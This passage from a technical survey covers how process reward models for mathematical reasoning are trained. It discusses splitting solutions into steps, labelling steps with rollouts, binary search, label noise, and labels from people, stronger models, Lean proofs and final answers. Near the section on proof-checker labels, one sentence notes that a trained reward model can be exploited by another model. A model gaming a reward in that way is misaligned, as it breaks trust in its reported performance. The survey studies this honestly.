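Merging steps can also hide an error that the solver later repairs. *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Hu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) joins a fixed number of neighbouring steps and gives the merged step the label of its last member. In its example, steps 4 and 7 of a seven-step solution are wrong. With groups of four, the first group ends at step 4 and gets a negative label. With groups of three, steps 4 to 6 form one group, which gets a positive label because step 6 is correct, so the coarse labels no longer show the error in step 4. If a group covered the whole solution, the PRM would in effect be an ORM.

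Hu and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the original single steps in the training data and moving from merged steps to single ones during training. With groups of two, the average accuracy of Best-of-N selection rose in all 12 of their comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Groups of four were less reliable, and with one of the three training objectives they did worse on MATH-500 than no merging. None of these tests measured whether the PRM could locate an error. *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) merges only two steps at a time because a group of four might contain one positive, two negative and one neutral step, and no simple rule gives such a mixture a sensible label.

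Zheng and colleagues suggest training PRMs to judge reasoning at several scales, with one score for a small unit such as a line and another for the chunk around it. A negative verdict on a chunk could then prompt a closer look at its lines. This would combine the context of a chunk with the precision of a smaller step, but it would require labels at both levels.

### Long thinking traces

How a solution is cut matters more for reasoning models because their traces are so long. Xiong and colleagues report that, for most open reasoning models, splitting at blank lines gives more than 150 pieces per trace, each about 30 tokens long. Belkhiter and colleagues found averages of 95 to 117 pieces on MATH-500 problems for three reasoning models. On AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 469 pieces of about 28 tokens, which is often no more than a sentence.

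At 16 rollouts per piece, labelling a trace with 150 pieces takes 2,400 rollouts. Longer correct solutions are also more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of rejecting each correct step, it accepts 93% of fully correct solutions with seven steps but only 22% of those with 150.

Splitting at blank lines has some justification in these traces. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted paragraphs by the kind of mental process they contained, and 82% contained exactly one. On a sample of 100 traces, cutting by sentence raised the share of single-process pieces from 73% to 89%, but also increased the average number of pieces from 112 to 182. However, a paragraph with only one kind of process may still be too incomplete to judge. A derivation spread over ten short paragraphs would count as ten single-process pieces, although a judge might need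 to see all of them together.

Larger units are therefore attractive for long traces, and DeltaBench, a test set made from such traces, groups the text into sections. Xiong and colleagues also expected their chunks to be particularly useful for long traces, but lacked the computing resources to try them on reasoning models.

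## Labelling chunks by how often their continuations succeed

Each chunk of a solution needs a label before a judge can learn from it, and rollouts can supply one using only an answer key. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rollouts to train process reward models (PRMs) without human labels, and later groups have largely kept its method. The paper took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program judges a position by playing on from it.

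### Q-values and their estimates

Suppose that a solver π has divided its solution to a problem x into chunks a_1, …, a_H. The Q-value after chunk i is the probability that π reaches the right answer when it starts again from the end of that chunk. Xiong and colleagues write it as an expected reward,

Q_i = E[r*(x, a_1, …, a_H)],

where the chunks up to a_i stay as they are, π samples the rest, and r* is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. There is no direct way to read this probability off the model. The researchers therefore sample M rollouts from the end of chunk i and use the share that succeed as an estimate:

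q_i = (rollouts that reach the right answer) / M.

Rollouts from the problem alone give q_0, the solver's pass rate before it has written anything.

Wang, Li and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per step from LLemma-7B, an open maths model, and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They tried both hard labels, which are 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does, and soft labels, which are the success rate. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

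Hard labels based on four rollouts per step from a Llama 2 70B solver agreed with hand marks on 86% of 160 GSM8K steps. Older automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of a reference solution, reached 61% to 76%.

Researchers disagree about whether hard or soft labels train a better PRM. *Math-Shepherd* found no substantial difference and used hard labels for convenience. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, preferred soft labels, which gave 70.1% accuracy on a small set of test steps, against 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found little difference on 3 million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were clearly better when they kept only the half on which rollouts and a second model agreed.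 They argue that a step is either right or wrong, so giving a correct step a soft label of 0.6 blurs the distinction.

Zhang's group also tried stricter hard labels, which required the success rate to exceed a cut-off between 1/8 and 7/8. The higher the cut-off, the worse the PRM became at both choosing solutions and locating errors. This is probably because solvers often fail on hard problems even from a sound step, so a strict cut-off labels many correct steps as wrong.

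### Finding the failing step by binary search

Luo and colleagues, at Google, use a binary search to find the first error without sampling rollouts after every step. They take a solution with a wrong answer, split it at the midpoint and sample eight rollouts from there. If any rollout succeeds, they treat the first half as sound and search the second half. If all eight fail, the error is probably in the first half, so they search there. They repeat this until one step remains.

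With k rollouts per test and T steps, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to k log T instead of kT. In the paper's example, tests after steps 4, 6 and 7 give success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the search ends at step 7. At eight rollouts per test, that takes 24 rollouts, compared with 56 for testing steps 1 to 7 in turn. At 16 rollouts per test, a thinking trace with 150 pieces would need at most eight tests, or 128 rollouts, instead of 2,400.

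The search works only if rollouts can succeed from every point before the error and from no point after it. Long thinking traces often break this condition, because the model may make a mistake, notice it and recover. A test after such a mistake can succeed, and the search then moves on to later steps and misses the mistake. One unlucky test can also send the search into the wrong half, and the procedure has no way to correct this.

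Luo's group saves more by keeping the rollouts. Each rollout is a complete solution, so one with a wrong answer can be the next to search, and the prefixes already tested form a tree. The method, called OmegaPRM, ranks the candidates mainly by the score

α^(1 − q) · β^(length / L),

where q is the success rate at the prefix where the rollout began. The group set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500 tokens. The score is highest for short rollouts from prefixes where the solver usually succeeds. A wrong answer from such a prefix contains a mistake that the solver could have avoided, and Luo and colleagues expect a PRM to learn most from those.

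With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples, 75 times as many as the 200,000 produced by testing every step. Binary search alone would reduce the computation by a factor of about four for solutions divided into 16 pieces, the target number, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

### Three rules for turning success rates into labels

A search that stops at the first zero finds the point where the solver's last chance disappears, which may come well after the point where most of its chances did. Xiong and colleagues therefore estimated the success rate after every chunk, with M = 16, and compared three rules for turning the rates into labels:

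- **Absolute:** the chunk is good if q_i > 0 and bad if q_i = 0. This is the hard label from *Math-Shepherd*.
- **Ratio:** the chunk is good if q_i / q_{i−1} > γ, and otherwise bad.
- **Effective reward:** the chunk is good if q_i + α(b_i − b_{i−1}) > 0, and otherwise bad, where b_i = 1 − (1 − q_i)^n.

The best-of-n success rate, b_i, is the chance that at least one of n independent rollouts succeeds. Each rollout fails with probability 1 − q_i, so b_i = 1 − (1 − q_i)^n. A given fall in q_i lowers b_i more when q_i is already low. With n = 4, a fall in q_i from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers b_i by less than 0.002, but a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.17. The effective-reward rule comes from earlier work by Amrith Setlur and colleagues on rewarding progress.

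Xiong's group chose the settings by training quick judges that output only a label. They used n = 4 throughout, with γ = 0.8 and α = 0.4 for the 1.5B model and γ = 0.7 and α = 0.8 for the 7B model.

### A worked case

In this invented example, a solver passes a problem in 12 of 16 attempts, and one of its solutions has four chunks. The number of successful rollouts after chunks 1 to 4 is 13, 4, 3 and 0, respectively. The table gives the value each rule computes and the resulting label.

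| Chunk | Successes out of 16 | Absolute | Ratio, γ = 0.7 | Effective, α = 0.8 | Effective, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | Good | 1.08: good | 0.815: good | 0.814: good |
| 2 | 4 | Good | 0.31: bad | −0.002: bad | 0.124: good |
| 3 | 3 | Good | 0.75: good | 0.092: good | 0.140: good |
| 4 | 0 | Bad | 0: bad | −0.451: bad | −0.226: bad |

The success rate falls most at chunk 2, from 81% to 25%. The absolute rule still labels this chunk good because four rollouts from it reach the correct answer, and it gives its first bad label at chunk 4. The ratio rule labels chunk 2 bad because the ratio of successes after the chunk to successes before it is 4/13, or about 0.31, far below the threshold of 0.7.

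The effective-reward rule uses the best-of-4 success rate, which is 1 − (3/16)^4 = 0.9988 before chunk 2 and 1 − (12/16)^4 = 0.6836 after it, a change of −0.3152. With α = 0.8, the value is 0.25 − 0.8 × 0.3152, or about −0.002, so the chunk only just fails. With α = 0.4, the value is about 0.124, so it passes. The paper prints the condition for a bad label as "= 0", but values below 0, like this one at α = 0.8, must also count as bad.

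The effective-reward rule is the more lenient of the two relative rules at these settings. Even when all 16 rollouts succeed before a chunk, it labels the chunk bad only if 4 or fewer succeed afterwards at α = 0.8, or 2 or fewer at α = 0.4. The ratio rule with γ = 0.7 labels the same chunk bad if 11 or fewer succeed afterwards.

To motivate the relative rules, Xiong and colleagues compare a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% with one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The absolute rule treats these steps alike, but so do both relative rules at the settings used in the paper. The ratio for the second step is 0.92, above both values of γ, and its effective reward is also well above 0. In practice, the relative rules penalise only large falls in the success rate.

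The relative rules give chunk 3 a good label, although it follows a bad chunk, because it lowers the number of successes only from 4 to 3. Under the prefix labels of Jia's group, chunk 3 would be wrong because the text up to that point contains an error. The difference doesn't affect a test of first-error location, where only the earliest bad verdict counts. It does affect what a judge learns, because the relative rules make chunk 3 a training example whose correct verdict is "Positive" even though it follows a mistake. Zhang and colleagues avoid such examples by deleting every step after the first one from which all rollouts fail.

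The label of chunk 3 is also fragile. With γ = 0.8, the setting for the smaller model, the chunk's ratio of 0.75 would make it bad, but one more successful rollout would make it good again. The formula needs a convention for any chunk after chunk 4, because calculating its ratio would mean dividing by zero.

### Errors from too few rollouts

Sixteen rollouts give only a rough estimate of the Q-value after a chunk. If the true value is 0.1, all 16 rollouts fail with probability 0.9^16, or 18.5%. When that happens, the absolute rule labels the chunk bad even though the solver can succeed from it. With eight rollouts, the number used in *Math-Shepherd* and by Luo's and Zhang's groups, the probability is 43%.

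Relative labels depend on two estimated success rates, so sampling error in either can affect them. Suppose a chunk leaves the true success rate unchanged at 0.5. With 16 rollouts before the chunk and 16 after it, the ratio of the two estimates is 0.7 or lower about 17% of the time, so a threshold of γ = 0.7 would label about 17% of such chunks bad by chance. A threshold of γ = 1 would reject 57% of them. This may be why Xiong's group, which also tried 1.0 and 1.2, chose thresholds below 1.

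Using 64 rollouts instead of 16 reduces the false-alarm rate in this example from 17% to about 3%, but takes four times the computation. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses an adaptive search that starts with 6 rollouts and can go up to 32, so it doesn't always have to run the maximum.

Under the absolute rule, though, extra rollouts make a wrong step more likely to be labelled good. Suppose the solver reaches the right answer from a wrong step only 5% of the time, by luck or by correcting itself. The chance of at least one success, and so of a good label, is 19% with 4 rollouts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. As the number of rollouts grows, the rule comes closer to accepting every step from which success is possible. Wang, Li and colleagues found that their hard labels became less accurate beyond four rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Their soft labels kept moving closer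 to the human marks.

### Errors that come from the solver

Some labelling errors would remain even with unlimited rollouts, because the Q-value depends on the solver as well as the step. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on rollout labels therefore turns a PRM into a value model, which predicts whether the solver will later succeed. The difference between judging a step and predicting success matters in three situations.

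A strong solver can recover from a wrong step, and the step then gets a good label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives an example in which a solution to a problem about the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on such labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, while a PRM trained on labels that didn't credit rollouts that corrected an earlier mistake gave it 42.6.

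A weak solver can fail after a correct step. In another example from the same paper, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored this step 40.3, while the one trained on the corrected labels scored it 90.6. These scores come from trained PRMs, so they show the effect of the labels indirectly.

A rollout can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, and the program that checks final answers still counts it as a success. Experts who checked solutions for Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench found far more right answers with flawed working on competition problems than on school ones. Those solutions were not rollouts, but they suggest that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems.

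Problem difficulty may also explain why reported label accuracy varies so much. The 86% in *Math-Shepherd* was measured on grade-school problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared hard rollout labels with human ones on a test set from PRM800K, whose problems are more difficult, and found accuracy of 61% to 67% across seven solvers from the Qwen2.5 family.

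Bigger solvers didn't help there. A 32B general model reached 63%, while a 1.5B maths model reached 67%. *Math-Shepherd*, however, found that larger solvers gave better labels on GSM8K. One possible explanation is that a more capable solver fails less often after correct steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones, so the net effect depends on the problems and on how readily the model corrects itself.

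### Where the labels put the first error

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, examined whether predicted errors fall earlier or later than the errors experts marked. For the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, they sampled eight rollouts after each step with each of four open solvers, and treated the first step with no successful rollouts as the predicted error. They also measured each solver's pass rate on the problem itself, from 16 attempts.

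Predictions that came too early were concentrated on problems with low pass rates, as one would expect if the solver couldn't finish a correct solution. With the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late were most common on problems it usually solved, where it could repair an error and carry on. With a Llama model, they were spread more evenly. Labels were most accurate on problems with high pass rates, though even there the predicted error tended to be too late, usually by only a step or two.

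This pattern led Ding's group to adjust the labels near the predicted error. For a step at the predicted error or up to two steps before it, the label becomes

min(q_i / q_0, 1),

the success rate divided by the solver's pass rate on the problem. Earlier steps keep the hard label. In the worked case, the predicted error is chunk 4 and the pass rate is 12/16, so the labels for chunks 1 to 4 are 1, 0.33, 0.25 and 0. Chunk 2 no longer counts as fully correct, and the PRM learns that the error may lie earlier than the rollouts indicate.

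Dividing by the pass rate also makes labels from different solvers more comparable. If a weak solver succeeds in 2 of 16 continuations from a chunk, the chunk's soft label is 0.125, which looks poor. But if the solver also succeeds in only 2 of 16 attempts from the problem alone, the chunk has not lowered its success rate, and the adjusted label is 1.

### How far relative labels and filtering help

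The ratio rule corrects for a weak solver similarly, but compares each chunk with the one before it instead of with the start of the solution. It doesn't help when a strong solver recovers from every mistake. If the success rate is 0.9 both before and after a wrong chunk, the absolute, ratio and effective-reward rules all label the chunk good. No other calculation on those two rates could detect the error, so a method has to read the text to find it.

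Several groups therefore filter the data before or after sampling. Luo and colleagues made 32 attempts at each of 12,000 training problems and dropped those that the solver always or never solved. The solver may well recover from a wrong step on a problem it always solves, and every correct step looks bad on a problem it never solves. Xiong's group applied the same test with 16 attempts and kept 40,000 problems. Such a filter still keeps a problem that the solver gets right in 31 of 32 attempts, so much of the scope for recovering from wrong steps remains.

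Filtering can also work on single rollouts. The method described earlier, in which a language model reads the successful rollouts and discounts those that corrected the step in question, improved label accuracy for all seven solvers in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. For the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solver, agreement with human labels rose from 61% to 68% when a 7B model read the rollouts, and to 71% with a 14B model. The method doesn't address failures that follow a correct step, because a later failure is no evidence of what went wrong earlier. The paper handles those cases with a training method that revises doubtful labels.

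### Cost and class balance

Rollouts need no annotators, but they take a lot of computation. Xiong and colleagues needed 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, or about 2,700 GPU-hours, to label data with their 7B model. Their data for the 1.5B model contain about 3.5 million chunks, each with 16 rollouts, for a total of about 55 million rollouts.

Ding and colleagues reduced the computation needed by choosing which solutions to examine. At eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution takes 80, and if its answer is right, the rollouts mostly confirm that the steps are fine. When the solver usually got a problem right, the group therefore accepted its right-answer solutions as correct throughout, without any rollouts. They examined only the wrong-answer solutions to those same problems. With a 1.5B solver, they reported using 6% of the standard method's inference compute. However, some of the solutions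 accepted without checking will contain errors.

Early chunks also take more compute to label than late ones, because each rollout has to generate most of the solution. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) measured an extreme case with AI agents that repair computer networks. One GPU-hour was enough for 618 continuations from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three turns. Valuing every action in 30 runs would have taken an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours. Much of that time would have gone to rebuilding the simulated network and replaying the earlier actions for each continuation, which maths rollouts don't need.

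With the 1.5B model, Xiong's group labelled 70.2% of chunks good under the absolute rule, so a judge could match 70.2% of the labels by always answering "Positive". To prevent this, the group discarded good examples at random until the two classes were equal. Balancing therefore removes about 40% of the absolute labels. Under the ratio rule with γ = 0.8, 56.5% of the labels were good, so balancing removes only 13%. The same rollouts therefore yield nearly 50% more training examples under the ratio rule.

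## Labels from people, stronger models, proof checkers and final answers

Rollouts show whether a solver can still reach the right answer from a step, but they don't check the step itself. People, stronger models and proof checkers can check it directly, at very different costs. Four methods from 2026 are designed to work with few or no step labels.

### PRM800K: labels from people

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. A version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to write each step on a new line, wrote all the solutions. The labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and the labels stop at the first negative step. The neutral mark let the researchers decide later whether to count an ambiguous step as good or bad.

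The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the group moved 4,500 from the MATH test set into training. The remaining 500 test problems became MATH-500.

Because labelling was expensive, the researchers mainly showed labellers "convincing" wrong-answer solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but were scored highly by the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM had therefore scored at least one step wrongly in each solution. The researchers retrained the PRM several times during the project and used each new version to choose more solutions.

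When the final PRM picked the best of many sampled solutions to each MATH-500 problem, its pick was correct for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model (ORM), and its lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the PRM reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM was trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. A controlled test with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman's group used the large PRM to label data for smaller models. When trained on the same solutions, the smaller models did better with step labels than with outcome labels at every dataset size. The group also estimated that choosing convincing solutions with wrong answers made labelling 2.6 times as efficient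 as choosing solutions at random. Both results depend on treating the large PRM's labels as correct.

PRM800K also covers only one generator and one source of problems, and it contains a disproportionate number of wrong answers. A judge can learn almost nothing from it about recovery from a mistake. The 2023 study measured only how well the PRM chose solutions, not how accurately a PRM trained on these labels could locate errors.

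### Labels from a stronger model

The small-scale experiments in 2023 were an early case of one model labelling data for another. People now usually prompt a capable general model to check each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, compared this method with rollouts and human labels in January 2025. They trained the same 7B maths model on each kind of label and tested it on ProcessBench, where the score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on fully correct ones.

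| Source of labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

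Human labels gave the best average score with the fewest samples. They covered only MATH problems, but their advantage also held on the two harder sets. Rollout labels did best only on grade-school problems, where the solver rarely fails after a correct step.

Only the second and third rows compare labels on the same solutions. PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, chosen to be hard to judge, so some of the advantage of human labels may come from that choice.

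On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on the 72B model's labels was much less likely to reject correct solutions than the one trained on Qwen's rollout labels, but it still missed most errors. It accepted 97% of the fully correct solutions and located 25% of the errors, while the PRM trained on rollout labels accepted 41% and located 13%. The PRM trained on human labels accepted 87% and located 36%.

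A PRM trained on another model's labels also learns that model's systematic errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted as a critic, so its labels must have contained many mistakes. The 7B PRM trained on these labels scored almost 15 points lower than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Rollouts and a reading model tend to fail for different reasons. Rollout labels go wrong because of what the solver does after a step, whereas a reading model may miss a false statement. Zhang's group therefore introduced consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error.

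Suppose a solution's first error is at step 3. If the solver can repair it, the rollouts may not fail until step 5. If the model correctly chooses step 3, the filter discards the solution because the two methods disagree. If the model also chooses step 5, the solution stays in the data with a wrong label. The filter can't remove mistakes that both methods make, and it is probably more likely to keep solutions whose errors are easy to find.

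About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed the filter. A PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels. At this scale, filtering reduced the amount of training data needed, but the PRM still did worse than one trained on human labels.

The gap closed when the group filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, 17 points more than the PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K. A 72B version scored 78.3. Automatic labels can therefore train a better PRM than human labels when they are clean enough and there are many more of them. The result doesn't show that a filtered label is better than a human label, because the filtered set was more than five times the size of the human one.

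### Labels from proof checkers

People and models can overlook mistakes. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language, applies its rules exactly, but its results are hard to connect to sentences of ordinary mathematics.

*LeanPRM*, from October 2026, makes this connection when the proof is written:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary prose with a piece of Lean code. The model never sees Lean's output, so it can't repair its errors.
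2. Lean checks the code. If a step fails, a second model decides whether the cause is the mathematics or only the formal syntax. It gets one attempt to repair a syntax error.
3. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and everything after it count as incorrect. The judge trains on the prose and these labels, without the code.

In one six-step proof, step 5 is an unjustified claim that an operation leaves an element x unchanged. Lean rejects the matching code, so steps 1 to 4 are labelled correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect.

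From about 17,800 theorem statements, this procedure produced 10,634 usable proofs with 152,005 step labels. Most of the loss came from failed checks, duplicates and quality control. Quality control mattered because Lean can reject sound mathematics, for example when an automated command fails to complete an easy step.

The researchers audited the labels by having Claude Opus 5 check proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Most of these 20 failures seemed to concern the formal code, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was in a code-related category. However, the two largest mathematical categories remain in the data, and in each of them Claude judged 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong to be sound. Passing Lean's check is therefore strong evidence that a step is correct,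 but failing it is much weaker evidence of an error.

*LeanPRM* also compares these labels with PRM800K. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B as generative judges, using the same method and number of updates. The measures differ between rows of the table, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | What it contains | No training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
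| ProcessBench | Solutions to school and competition problems | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Hard2Verify | Solutions to Olympiad problems | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench | Solutions with planted errors | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Graded Olympiad proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs labelled by the same Lean procedure | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |

Training on human labels gave clearly better results on ProcessBench, where training on Lean labels barely improved on the untrained model. Lean labels gave better results on the other four tests, though the last of these shares its labelling procedure with the Lean training data. These results fit the differences in training data, since the human-labelled PRM800K consists of solutions with short final answers, like those in ProcessBench, whereas the Lean data consist of proofs. Lean also rejects any unjustified step, while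 ProcessBench is more lenient about missing justifications.

Kamoi and colleagues, cited in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), train step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotation. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) takes its training steps from symbolic chains. Each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and is labelled by whether it is valid given the steps before it. These labels avoid having to match prose to code, but the reasoning is more regular than a model's usual working.

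Training a PRM on checked labels doesn't guarantee that its judgements are correct. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out, a PRM is still a learned model, which another model can learn to exploit.

### Revising doubtful rollout labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from January, presents the first of the four 2026 methods, which starts from rollout labels and is designed to repair them. It uses 128,000 solutions with about a million steps in total and eight rollouts per step. In the first stage, which is the filter described earlier, a 7B model discounts the self-correcting rollouts.

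The second stage lets the PRM revise the labels that remain. The PRM first trains on them with the usual cross-entropy loss, which for a step with label y and predicted score s is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

Training moves the PRM's score s for each step towards the step's label y. The trained PRM then scores every step again, and if s and y differ by more than a threshold δ, s becomes the new label. A new PRM is trained on the revised labels, and the process repeats. The threshold is 0.3 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. For example, a step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.85 gets the new label 0.85. A step labelled 1 and scored at 0.8 keeps its label in the first round, but the same score would change its label to 0.8 in the third.

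The average ProcessBench score was 30.4 with plain rollout labels, 44.3 after the 7B model discounted the self-correcting rollouts, and 57.4 after the rounds of revision. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on about 12 times as many samples, scored 73.5. The paper doesn't include a PRM trained only on human labels, but 57.4 is close to the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got by training a closely related 7B model on the human-labelled PRM800K.

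Revision can overwrite a correct label when the PRM confidently accepts a false step. The paper argues that few labels are wrong after the first stage, so a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong. Its figures give only limited support for this. For the solver used to make the training data, the corrected labels agreed with human ones on 69% of test steps, up from 67%. The gain on ProcessBench suggests that the PRM still learned enough from the other labels to correct many of the bad ones.

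### Training on a model's own probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor final answers. Their May paper relies on the probabilities that a general model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. Let p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ be these probabilities for step t. If the first error is at step j, the steps before it should get a plus and step j a minus, so the score for that position is

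S(j) = log p_j⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log p_t⁺.

If there is no error, the score is the sum of log p_t⁺ over all the steps.

The cosine solution has five paragraphs, numbered 0 to 4, and the false identity is in paragraph 2. Suppose the model assigns the paragraphs probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 (invented figures) for a plus label. The probability that the first error is in paragraph 2 is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or about 0.65. The probability of no error is the product of all five numbers, about 0.05. Paragraph 2 is the most probable location of the first error, which is correct.

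The method scores about 13 solutions together. It places them one after another in the model's input, with their proposed marks, so that the earlier solutions serve as examples for the later ones. The PRM, a lightly modified copy of the same 14B model, learns to propose positions that maximise

E[S(j_1, …, j_N)] + (γ/N) Σ_n H_n,

where S is now the average score over N solutions and H_n is the entropy of the PRM's prediction for solution n. The entropy term stops the PRM from becoming certain too early. The group also added a penalty, because the joint score could reward useless patterns such as "every solution is correct" or "every first step is wrong".

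Gadetsky and colleagues trained their unsupervised PRM on the text of PRM800K with the labels removed. On ProcessBench, it scored 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, averaging about 48. The original 14B model averaged about 37 using the same scoring rule on one solution at a time. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a supervised version on the human labels, but their ProcessBench comparison includes only the original model. The unsupervised PRM scored about eight points lower than the smaller, maths-specialised PRM that Zhang's group trained on human labels, which scored 56.5.

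The improvement shows that a model's probabilities contain more information about errors than its separate verdicts do. But all of that information comes from the model itself, so training would probably not correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

### Treating a solution as a bag of prefixes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All*, published in June by Jia and colleagues, trains a model on whole-solution labels. It borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items, called a bag, and the model learns which items account for the label. Here the bag is the solution and the items are its prefixes. The solution is wrong if at least one prefix contains an error.

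The PRM gives each prefix a probability of error, p_t. A pooling rule combines these into one prediction for the solution, which training compares with the final-answer label. The most direct rule, taking the largest p_t, failed in practice. Because the last prefix contains the whole solution, the PRM could predict the label from that prefix alone. It gave almost every earlier prefix a value near 0 and became, in effect, an ORM.

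Jia's group instead used a weighted average,

p̂ = Σ_t w_t p_t, with w_t = exp(p_t/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

Prefixes with a higher predicted probability of error get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature α controls how uneven the weights are, so the result approaches the maximum when α is very small and a plain average when it is very large.

The cosine solution shows why α matters. Its true prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, so a perfect PRM would predict those values. With α = 0.2, they give p̂ = 0.996, close to the solution's label of 1. With α = 1, they give only 0.80, so training would raise the values of the two sound prefixes to bring p̂ closer to 1, even though the PRM was already right. This is why the group's proof that the method can recover the true prefix labels requires α to be small enough. But if α is too small, nearly all the training signal goes to one prefix.

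For their main test, Jia and colleagues took the 445,000 Math-Shepherd solutions, discarded the step labels and trained on only the final-answer labels. A 7B model trained this way scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, against 27.8 for the same model trained on the rollout labels. For a 3B model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. They chose α = 1 from 20 values by testing on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may inflate the score on that part. The 7B score is well below the 56.5 from human step labels on the same base model, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still lags behind human supervision.

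A second experiment came much closer to the results of supervised training. The researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and reduced the human step labels to one label per solution, which recorded whether it contained any error. Qwen3-4B scored 64.3 when trained on these labels, nearly the same as with the full step labels. This suggests that a PRM can learn to locate errors from reliable labels of which solutions contain them. People are still needed to provide those labels, because someone has to read a solution with a right answer to know that none of its steps is flawed.

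Wrong whole-solution labels don't seem to explain most of the difference between 40.2 and 64.3. When the group replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled correct, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The two experiments also used different base models, solutions and temperatures, any of which could explain more of the difference.

### Tracking breaks and repairs

The September method combines a small set of human step labels with many final-answer labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the reasoning after each step as either valid or invalid. The PRM predicts a break probability b_t, the chance that step t turns valid reasoning invalid, and a repair probability r_t, the chance that it does the opposite. If v_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

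v_t = v_{t−1}(1 − b_t) + (1 − v_{t−1})r_t, with v_0 = 1.

Suppose v is 0.95 and the next step has b = 0.9 and r = 0.05. The value falls to about 0.10. If the following step corrects the error, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the value rises to about 0.81. The prefix labels of Jia's group could not return to "correct" after such a correction.

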